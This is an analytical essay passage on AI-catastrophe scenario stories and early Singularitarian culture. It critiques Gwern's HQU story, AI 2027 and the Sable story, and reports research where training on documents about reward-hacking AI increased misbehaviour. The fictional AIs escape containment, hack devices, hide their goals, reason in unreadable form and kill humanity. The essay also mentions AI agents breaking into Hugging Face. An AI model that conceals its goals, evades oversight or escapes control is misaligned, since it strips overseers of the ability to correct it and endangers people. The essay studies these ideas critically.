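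People who reason this way treat the film as a historical case, though they seldom believe it. They point out that smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might cite a war in medieval Italy. Yudkowsky caught himself doing the same thing. Someone had argued that Vinge expected little from brain-computer interfaces, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was using details about a fictional character to defend a claim about real technology.

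His one exception was that an author's choices can be weak evidence of what the author expects, if there is reason to think the author was trying to forecast. This matters for scenario stories because some of their authors say they were trying to forecast.

### How a detail makes a forecast more convincing

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already measured part of the problem in an experiment that Yudkowsky described in *Conjunction Fallacy*. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations.

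The combination of an invasion and a suspension can't be more probable than the suspension, since every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Yet the forecasters' average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the combination. (These are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very high answers.) Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the whole sequence easier to believe.

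Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may also have usefully reminded the second group of a real danger that the first group had overlooked. But the danger was just as real for the first group, and should have raised their estimate at least as high. A reader who learns something from a scenario should therefore rate the outcome at least as probable as the scenario.

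Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. They asked other students for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, starting with the number over 55. Only 11% of this group made the mistake. Readers of a scenario story can do something similar by listing its steps and estimating the probability of each one separately.

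### Ten likely steps, and many possible routes

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%, so the story will probably not come true even though each step is likely.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
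| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The method is easy to abuse. A sceptic can make any story look improbable by splitting it into more steps and giving each one a cautious 80% probability, even if some steps are nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened.

A low probability for one chain of events also doesn't show that the ending is unlikely, because other chains may lead to the same place. If twenty independent routes each had an 11% chance of getting there, the chance that at least one did would be about 90%. Similarly, a weak chess player facing a very strong program can't predict its moves, and any particular sequence of moves is very improbable, but the player will almost certainly lose.

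However, routes to an AI catastrophe are not independent, because nearly all of them require an AI that is much more capable than today's, that has goals its makers didn't intend, and that people fail to stop. If all twenty routes share the first five of their ten steps, those five have a 33% chance of happening, and the catastrophe can't be more likely than that, however many ways the later steps could go. The details unique to one scenario therefore matter much less to a forecast than the steps it shares with the others.

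Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help set limits on its probability. They warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability. They pointed out that scenarios make a plan's success through a series of likely steps seem more probable than its failure, even when the two are equally probable, because failure can come about in many ways that each look unlikely.

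A scenario story can still answer people who say that something is impossible, provided they accept each step. To write one, an author has to decide who notices what and when, which often exposes an assumption that a general argument leaves out. A story with dates and numbers is also easier to criticize, because it can be shown to be wrong by a particular month, while a claim like "AI may soon be dangerous" has no date by which it must come true.

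### A takeoff from a routine experiment

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about machine learning, published *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022. He presented it as a story of a hard takeoff "using solely known sorts of NN & scaling effects" (NN means neural network) and hoped it would help readers stretch their imagination. He made a claim about what is possible and gave no probability.

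The story's headings count up from one second to one century. A researcher at the company MoogleBook starts a routine experiment, small enough to stay below an international reporting limit, and goes out to bars in San Francisco. The experiment evolves neural networks by trial and error. At 3 a.m. one of them, HQU, suddenly forms a concept of itself as an agent in a world. Nobody is watching the graphs, which show only a small bump.

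HQU's training data includes an old web page about "Clippy", an AI that turns on people to make paperclips. Because Clippy's circumstances match its own, HQU assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. It also calculates that Clippy would take control of its own reward signal and collect far more reward than any task offers. The reward is so large that even this tiny probability begins to affect HQU's choices. HQU starts to behave a little more like Clippy, then treats its own behaviour as further evidence that it is Clippy. Eventually it breaks into a badly written website and copies itself to an outside computer.

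The escaped AI exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency and spends the proceeds on computing power, at a rate of $50 million an hour. It then finds a bug in the Linux operating system and takes over about a billion devices. Within roughly a week of its escape, it has trained a successor, Clippy2, that matches the best human minds in almost every ability and exceeds them in most. This timescale fits the "days or hours" of the 2001 glossary. Within a month, tiny machines have destroyed humanity.

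Gwern deliberately made HQU's sudden insight improbable. Researchers in the story expected it only in models at least a hundred times larger, and Gwern admits that HQU had some luck. This is not a serious weakness, because companies run enormous numbers of experiments and only one has to be lucky. HQU's escape has also become easier to believe since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

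The jump from a billion stolen devices to Clippy2 is harder to accept. Gwern's arithmetic for the computing power is sound. HQU ran for a day on 4,096 chips, each worth at least eight ordinary devices, or about 33,000 device-days in total. Half a billion devices would provide 3.5 billion in a week, about 100,000 times as much. But he makes Clippy2 a thousand times the size of Clippy and, half in jest, calls it "something like log(1000)", or seven times, smarter. Seven is the natural logarithm of 1,000, whereas base 10 would give three and base 2 would give ten. No known law determines which is right, or how much smarter an AI has to be to match the best human minds.

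He also breaks his own rule here. Training such a large model on scattered devices would normally take so long that people would shut it down first, so the AI discovers a new method that cuts the training time from decades to days. This is not a known effect, and the takeoff would fail without it. The story makes a good case that a takeoff could begin with familiar technology, but not that familiar technology could complete it in a week.

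Yudkowsky's objection to stories in general applies to Gwern's story if anyone cites its plot as evidence that a fast takeoff is likely. Gwern's defence is that his aim was more modest. He also published an annotated version with references, so readers can check which steps in the plot have research behind them.

### A forecast written as a story

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, states a bolder aim: "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. To avoid choosing events for drama, the team wrote one period at a time without a particular ending in mind, then discarded the result and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending.

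The story follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, which trains AIs to speed up its own research. The table shows how much faster the company's algorithms improve than they would if its researchers worked without AI.

| Date in the story | Most advanced system | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times |
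| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, shortly before Agent-4 | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | 50 times |

In the version of AI 2027 where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder. Throughout the scenario, progress grows more slowly than the workforce. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best coder working at thirty times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast, because research also needs computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns.

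The argument also depends heavily on two other steps. The first is that OpenBrain's training can't distinguish honest answers from answers that merely look honest, so Agent-4 ends up with goals of its own and conceals them. The second is that from March 2027 the AIs think in long lists of numbers that people can't read. The authors wrote that the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if AIs still reasoned mostly in plain and faithful English. This disclosure is one of the best things about the scenario, because readers then know which assumption to watch.

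On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project reports that it has run more than thirty tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments. Most ended in superintelligence, though by different routes. Every exercise included cyberattacks, some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few included a third world war. These results give only limited support to the idea that many paths lead to superintelligence, because every exercise begins in April 2027, after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The players therefore never test the steps that sceptics doubt most. The project chose that date because it was the last point in the story that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

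The most detailed published criticism concerns the models behind the dates. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined how the team had predicted the arrival of a superhuman coder. The forecasters extended METR's time horizons, and gave about 40% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the total is:

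4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches infinity in less than four years, wherever it starts. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay relied on the same kind of calculation. When a Reddit user changed the starting time horizon in the team's simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder still came out as mid-2026. The forecast hardly depends on what AI can do today, so it is not really an extrapolation from today's AI.

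titotal then drew six curves that could each be said to fit the data, if one accepts plausible excuses for ignoring some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. titotal had no objection to rough models or to science fiction, but objected to treating rough models as rigorous research and "stapling them to hypothetical short stories". Readers who saw the graphs might think that the evidence had produced the plot.

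Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points, dropped one of their arguments for the curve and paid titotal $500. They defended the model as the least bad available, and thought forecasters had to include factors for which nobody had good data. A revised version moved the median date to 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, but still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 25% to 40%. They wrote that without the built-in acceleration the chance would be lower, though still above 10%.

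Other readers took positions in between. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed titotal's challenge but thought it demanded too close a fit with past data in places. *The practical value of flawed models*, which praised the critique, was written by someone who had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the simulation, because the curve looked suspicious.

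The criticism weakens the date more than the order of events. It also shows how easily a story can sound more confident than its authors. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, but that their median dates were somewhat later. The whole story is even less likely, because every event in it has to happen. If a superhuman coder had a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, and superintelligence then had a one-in-three chance of following within nine months, the chance of both would be 10%, even before counting the theft by China and the rest of the plot. Yet the title "AI 2027" puts the year into the kind of short label that Yudkowsky had warned about.

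One point in the story's favour is that people have been able to check it against events, which have so far run ahead of it on one important measure and behind it on another. The team also points to a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which predicted AIs that reason step by step in words, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. These are impressive successes, but the team selected them, and says only that the scenario also "got many things wrong". A fair assessment would need a complete list of hits and misses. The project has at least invited outside scrutiny, offering $100 for each error people find and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

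### Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, almost eighteen years after the essay on fictional evidence. The middle of its three parts is a story about an AI called Sable. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* notes the caveats that the story is just an example and that nobody can know for sure. A reader in the *IABIED Misc. Discussion Thread* reports that the book describes the story as a way to make things feel more real. So the story illustrates a conclusion that the first part of the book has already argued for.

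A company called Galvanic trains Sable and gives it a large set of math problems. Sable escapes the company's control and eventually kills humanity. It uses an engineered form of cancer and targets AI researchers first, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Like Agent-3, Sable reasons in numbers that people can't read. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a list of changes made for a video version, describes this kind of reasoning as one of several abilities that today's best models lack but could plausibly gain within a few years. The video's makers changed parts of the plot to bring Sable closer to current systems.

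The story depends on Sable developing goals that Galvanic did not intend, hiding them long enough to escape, and finding a way to turn its intelligence into physical power. The story only illustrates these steps, so the book's theoretical chapters have to show that they are likely.

Critics have complained that the theory is too thin to support a forecast. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that a book with such a title should be full of evidence, but that this one relies on "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies". The Spectator compares the parables that open the chapters to Rudyard Kipling's Just So Stories, which tell how the leopard got its spots and the camel its hump. Tales of this kind explain an outcome that is already known, and could be made to explain a different one just as well.

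The reader in the discussion thread had already accepted the book's conclusion and found the argument before the story "very tight", but thought the story lacked a convincing mechanism. For example, people already look out for the kind of attack on software suppliers that it describes. A sceptic could also object that describing androids being built in a barn in North Dakota is no argument that an AI could or would build them. This criticism is more damaging than a complaint about parables, because it means the story may not even show that its steps are possible.

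Clara Collier, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, argued that roughly the first two-thirds of the book repeat an argument made mostly between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI's values change beyond recognition during a foom. If progress is gradual, people may be able to notice the change in weaker systems and learn from it. *Contra Collier on IABIED* called her review disappointing but agreed that details matter, and welcomed the debates the book had started on topics from scaling laws to the speed of neurons.

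Defenders of the Sable story can rightly say that it is one example among many, so an unlikely plague or an implausible barn does not affect the book's conclusion. But if refuting the story would not weaken the book's argument, the story can't strengthen it either. Readers should be about as worried after the second part as they were after the first, unless the story has shown them a danger they had wrongly ruled out.

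Even so, Yudkowsky uses fiction more carefully in the book than the people he criticized in 2007. They started from a film and took their questions from it, whereas the book gives its general argument first. But many readers will probably remember the cancer after they have forgotten the caveats, and they may then treat Sable as a historical case, which he had warned against.

### Stories as training text

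Gwern's HQU becomes dangerous partly because it has read about a dangerous AI, and researchers have begun to test whether something similar can happen in real models. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats to obtain its reward. The model then cheated more often, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of cheating. Further training of the kind commercial models usually receive removed the most severe behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch and found that adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not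 eliminate them. The models were small, and the researchers added large amounts of text written for the purpose, so the results don't show how much a few famous novels or scenario stories affect the largest systems.

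## What did the vocabulary do for the people who used it?

On the early mailing lists, "hard takeoff" and "Sysop" were part of a larger private vocabulary. It also included words for how much of the future a person could face calmly, for people working to bring about the Singularity, and for people who stood in the way. These words helped those who used them decide whom to talk to and what to do.

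### Five levels of shock

In 1999 Yudkowsky published a scale of "future shock levels", which grades people by the technologies they can think about without alarm.

| Level | What a person at this level takes in stride | Typical people |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | Most of the public |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers and early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
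| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The Singularity and the end of life as people know it | Singularitarians |

Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* gave readers a quick way to find their own level. The levels below it should seem boring and the levels above it flaky. The institute, which promoted nanotechnology, called the scale "a key tool of memetic engineering", the deliberate shaping of ideas so that they spread. The institute suggested that careful wording could move people to higher levels.

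Yudkowsky also meant the scale to help with persuasion. He thought it was hard to introduce people to an idea more than one level above their own. Someone still uneasy about virtual reality might cope with medical immortality, but uploading would frighten them. A hard takeoff is an SL4 idea, so by this reasoning the people most ready to hear about one were at SL3, and most of them were already on the Extropians list.

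The Shock Level (SL) scale was supposed to measure composure, but in October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone used it to describe what fascinated people. Alex Bokov had just suggested that New Agers would score high. Yudkowsky put them at about SL −3, "since they can still be impressed by pyramids". He placed Luddites, his word for people who wanted to suppress technology, at "Shock Level Negative Two". The scale had become a way to rank people, with the group that invented it at the top.

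Some readers also took a high shock level as a sign of being right. A commenter on *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later LessWrong post, objected to the statement that higher levels "are considered more correct than lower shock levels", and asked who considered them so other than people at the higher levels. The commenter, a former Singularitarian, was comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, without believing it would happen. Similarly, none of the technology shocked Max More in 1998, but he still expected a surge and not a singularity.

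The confusion matters because if people expect every newcomer to reach the top of the scale as they learn more, they can dismiss a doubter as someone who has not climbed it yet. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, Worley told frightened transhumanists that they were probably suffering from "mild future shock" and that it should pass. He also allowed that some readers might be "honestly concerned", and asked them to help make the technology safe rather than block the work.

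### Who was allowed in

The first list for people at the top of the scale, which predated SL4, was a Singularitarian mailing list that Yudkowsky announced in April 1999 (*LIST*, 1999). He approved each subscriber himself. Applicants he didn't know had to send their intended first post, some information about themselves, or a reason he should be begging them to join.

Yudkowsky wanted people with time, brains, influence or money. Because Singularitarians seemed to have more brains than money, he was willing to relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Members had to treat posts as semi-confidential unless the author marked them public. A member could respond to an article and its author could answer, but then the exchange had to stop or move elsewhere. Members could also hold votes, and Yudkowsky wanted at least 80% support before anyone wrote that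 "Singularitarians believe" something.

The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of "whether a future is desirable in principle". Yudkowsky called such questions legitimate and sent them to the Extropians list, where people had been complaining that there was too little talk about what to do now. This was a sensible way to keep a working group on task, but it meant that the planners met only people who had already agreed that the plans were worth making.

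The later SL4 list was less closed. Newcomers could tell from its name what they would have to put up with, and the page for the associated chat room describes the room, unlike the list, as "sometimes newbie-friendly". But members could still argue about aims on the list, as Jeff Bone and Mark Waser did when they attacked the Sysop and the idea of a single AI. The list filtered out people who found the subject absurd, but not people who thought Yudkowsky was wrong.

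### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believed a singularity would happen. His surname was also invented. The Observer reported in 1995 that Extropians liked to take upbeat new names, as Max More had done, and that they had their own greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and handshake.

Yudkowsky later asked Plus for the word "Singularitarian" and changed its meaning. In December 2001, he explained that it now meant a "Singularity activist" rather than a "Singularity expecter". Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". He counted helping when a chance came along as 25% activism, looking for chances as 50%, and planning and creating them as 80%.

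Two of his other principles were also part of the definition:

- The Singularity had to be a natural event that people bring about with technology. Anyone who expected it to fulfil a prophecy could still join, but should keep quiet about it.
- It had to be for everyone. A person who hoped to be the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind was a "posthumanist", not a Singularitarian.

He also urged Singularitarians not to suppress one another's technologies, even those they considered dangerous. He presented this principle as a description of the community, and people could reject it and still call themselves Singularitarians.

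The new definition had no place for a person who expected a hard takeoff and wanted to prevent it. Yudkowsky himself would have trouble meeting it today, since he campaigns for a halt. The word has since drifted back towards Plus's meaning. steven0461, Trenor and Sotala note in *Singularitarianism* that Kurzweil used it for a different vision of his own. According to the Alignment Forum's copy of the entry, others apply it to anyone who predicts a singularity.

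Other words in the group's vocabulary expressed disapproval of what they named. The glossary in More (2001) has "deathism" for the acceptance of death, "neophobe" for someone who fears change, and "neg" for a habitual complainer. "Disasterbation", which David Krieger coined in 1993, means idly fantasising about catastrophes without considering how likely they are or how to prevent them. The term is a fair criticism of some disaster stories, but it also makes it easy to dismiss a warning without checking how likely the catastrophe is.

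Yudkowsky recognized the problem with loaded words when they counted against him. When Broderick proposed calling the Sysop a Monitor or a Custodian, Yudkowsky protested that a rational argument should begin with "a morally neutral term". He was right, but "Luddite" isn't morally neutral either.

### One project in place of laws

The first version of most technologies is usually poor, and other people improve it. If a hard takeoff gives the first system control of everything, there is no second version, and whoever builds the first one matters more than parliaments, markets or public opinion. This belief explains much of what the early Singularitarians planned to do.

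In his 2001 document for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky marked "Relinquishment", or giving up a technology, with a minus sign and "Selective Support" with a plus. He explained why in the *Principles*. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a very short global war, but still opposed banning it. He argued that a ban in the democracies would hand the work to rogue states and terrorists, and teach legislators to regulate AI. He did favour stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once somebody had developed them.

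*The Plan to Singularity* is more specific about politics. Yudkowsky wanted supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI and to "evade those regulations if they are successful". He suggested keeping copies of the work in several countries and being ready to move the project to Australia or China. If necessary, the programmers could continue anonymously over encrypted connections. He had already dropped a scheme to run the final program across the Internet, mainly because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

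He also hoped for a "rapid, quiet Transcendence". On the easiest path he could imagine, politicians would not interfere, television would not cover the subject, and opponents of technology would be "worrying about something else". He thought this was probably impossible because the idea would spread anyway. In the *Principles* he called the alternative, a Singularity that begins in public and lasts longer than milliseconds, "a madhouse" in which everyone who took it seriously would try to affect it.

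The secrecy was never complete, since Yudkowsky published all of this on the open web and the original plan was to develop the AI as an open-source project with volunteers from around the world. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note that a private research team would probably build the AI instead, because he now thought it would need fewer resources.

The preference for one project doesn't follow from a hard takeoff alone. Suppose, for illustration, that whichever AI comes first decides everything, and that a typical project has a 10% chance of making its AI safe. Supporting a careful small project with a 50% chance of making its AI safe, but only a 5% chance of finishing first, would raise humanity's overall chance from 10% to 12%. A law that raised every project's chance to 15% would do more good. The small project would be the better choice only if the projects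 the law reached had less than a 40% combined chance of finishing first.

Yudkowsky's case therefore depended at least as much on his low opinion of laws as on his view of takeoff speed. He had reason to doubt them, since nobody could inspect a program on a home computer in 2000. The most capable AI now needs data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are much easier to find.

His second argument against delay was that about 150,000 people die every day, and a good Singularity would end those deaths. A year's delay would therefore mean about 55 million more deaths. But with about six billion people alive at the time, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by just over 0.9 percentage points. He would have had to show that an extra year of safety work could not achieve even that. He answered that delay would make things worse, by driving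 the research into secret programmes and giving nanotechnology time to arrive first.

### The same premise, in public

Yudkowsky still thinks the first superintelligence could settle everything, but his advice is now nearly the reverse, and he no longer seems to hope that the public will look elsewhere. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to destroy an unauthorised data centre by air strike. Two years later, he and Soares published their book for a general audience.

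He no longer thought that he or anyone else knew how to make the first system Friendly, so there was no project left to support. He also came to think that only governments might stop the others. Unlike a small team's project, a treaty can't be kept secret, because voters, diplomats and inspectors need to understand what it is for.

The idea of "selective support" survives at AI companies. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now also wants the industry to slow down together, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were public. Yudkowsky's old plan treated open discussion mainly as a threat to the project, but Amodei's proposal depends on openness, because no company can confirm that its rivals have slowed down unless they let somebody check.

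### The charge that the story is religious

MacLeod's joke about a rapture for nerds became "the rapture of the nerds", and critics have since made the comparison with religion in more detail. Amor Mundi (2007), a blog critical of transhumanism, described a familiar shift from an overconfident "soon" to "the messianic cadences of 'Ultimately it will surely come!'" It pointed out that such rhetoric was already old, and taunted "triumphalist Singularitarians" by invoking Jacques de Vaucanson, who built lifelike automata in the eighteenth century. The introduction to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* compares Yudkowsky to the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. The interviewer is astonished that such clever men hold beliefs he finds preposterous, but he doesn't explain why Yudkowsky's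 are.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared popular books about robots and AI with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses and found four shared features. Both kinds of writer divide the world into good and bad, feel alienated from it, expect a perfect new world to replace it, and expect people to enter that world in purified bodies. In the modern version, the bad things are ignorance and mortal flesh, and the new body is a computer. Geraci drew on a close reading of the books and on time he spent among roboticists and in the virtual world Second Life. He also argued that promises of this new world helped researchers win prestige and funding.

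Geraci drew mainly on Moravec and Kurzweil, whose books Vinge recommended in 2005 as reading on the *soft* takeoff. The resemblance he found is therefore strongest in the promise of a new life as software, which can arrive over decades. We can learn little from it about whether the change would be sudden.

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the criticism to seven overlapping movements in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, whose acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements inspired the race to build AGI, promise utopia while warning of extinction, and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Their evidence is mostly historical. They traced shared members, donors and ideas, and pointed out that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism",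 was a leading eugenicist. They prefer AI systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test.

The early texts confirm part of this lineage. Yudkowsky wrote in the *Principles* that the Singularitarians came out of "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which came out of libertarian science fiction. He did not mention eugenics, but a movement's account of its own origins may omit embarrassing ones.

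### How good are the replies?

The Singularitarians expected to be compared to a religion and tried to prevent it. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky distinguished technology from magic by whether people press a button or chant a spell, and wrote that his allies were not "sitting in a circle chanting over a computer". In October 2000, Elaine Walker told the Extropians list that she found an older version of their principles easy "to remember and to chant". Yudkowsky replied that she cared about the same qualities as he did and sent her a link to his own. Mark Plus had been less accommodating in 1991, when he coined a word for recovering from belief in a God, according to *Lexicon of Terms*, an online copy of the movement's glossary.

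An older version of the LessWrong entry, preserved on the Alignment Forum, argues that the movement has no authoritarian dogma, requires no mystical beliefs, and offers believers nothing that unbelievers will not also receive. The last point is the strongest, since only the faithful rise in the Christian rapture. Yudkowsky explicitly rejected the idea that people's beliefs would affect their fate, and in the Sysop Scenario everyone alive received the same share. The one notorious exception came in 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had foreseen it and failed to help. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and the idea never became part of the usual case for a hard takeoff.

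Defenders can also say that a forecast's resemblance to prophecy has no bearing on whether it is true. A forecast of nuclear winter describes a sudden end to the present world too, and physicists assess it by calculating how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Hard takeoff likewise has a proposed mechanism to check, which a prophecy lacks. People can ask whether each improvement in an AI makes the next one easier, and can measure how much AI speeds up research.

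This reply is a better defence of the arguments than of the people who made them. Anyone who can follow the argument for a hard takeoff should judge it directly. But many readers have to rely on the judgement of the people who make it, so it matters whether those people strongly wanted to believe it. Yudkowsky plainly did. In the *Principles* he hoped for "Apotheosis", endless growth for every human being, and wrote that working towards it let him look any abused child or cancer patient "squarely in the eye". He said he might be a fanatic, but would try not to be stupid about it. Someone who takes that much comfort from an idea may be right, but his confidence is weaker evidence than the confidence of someone with no stake in it.

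The early writers disagreed sharply about how things would turn out. Vinge called a hard takeoff a very bad thing, Max More expected no sudden change, and Yudkowsky considered a "Shiva-Singularity" that would kill everyone and might still be worth pursuing. This disagreement suggests that they didn't share a fixed creed, but it doesn't rule out a religious pattern, since religious believers have long disagreed about who will be saved and when.

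The charge about dates holds up well. Worley wrote that Singularitarians expected the event by about 2030, and that most of them agreed that if it had not happened by then, a disaster had probably prevented it. This ignores the simplest explanation, that the forecast was wrong. He also called the Singularity inevitable, whereas Yudkowsky had called it a possible outcome. Yudkowsky's own dates of 2005 and 2010 were targets for a project, and he said they were not the most likely dates, so their passing shows a failed plan rather than a failed prophecy.

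The complaint that a few people were preparing to decide for everyone is also valid, even if nobody had ever mentioned religion. Yudkowsky himself raised the ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory in the plan. He called it "somewhat moot" because the average guy would find out eventually.
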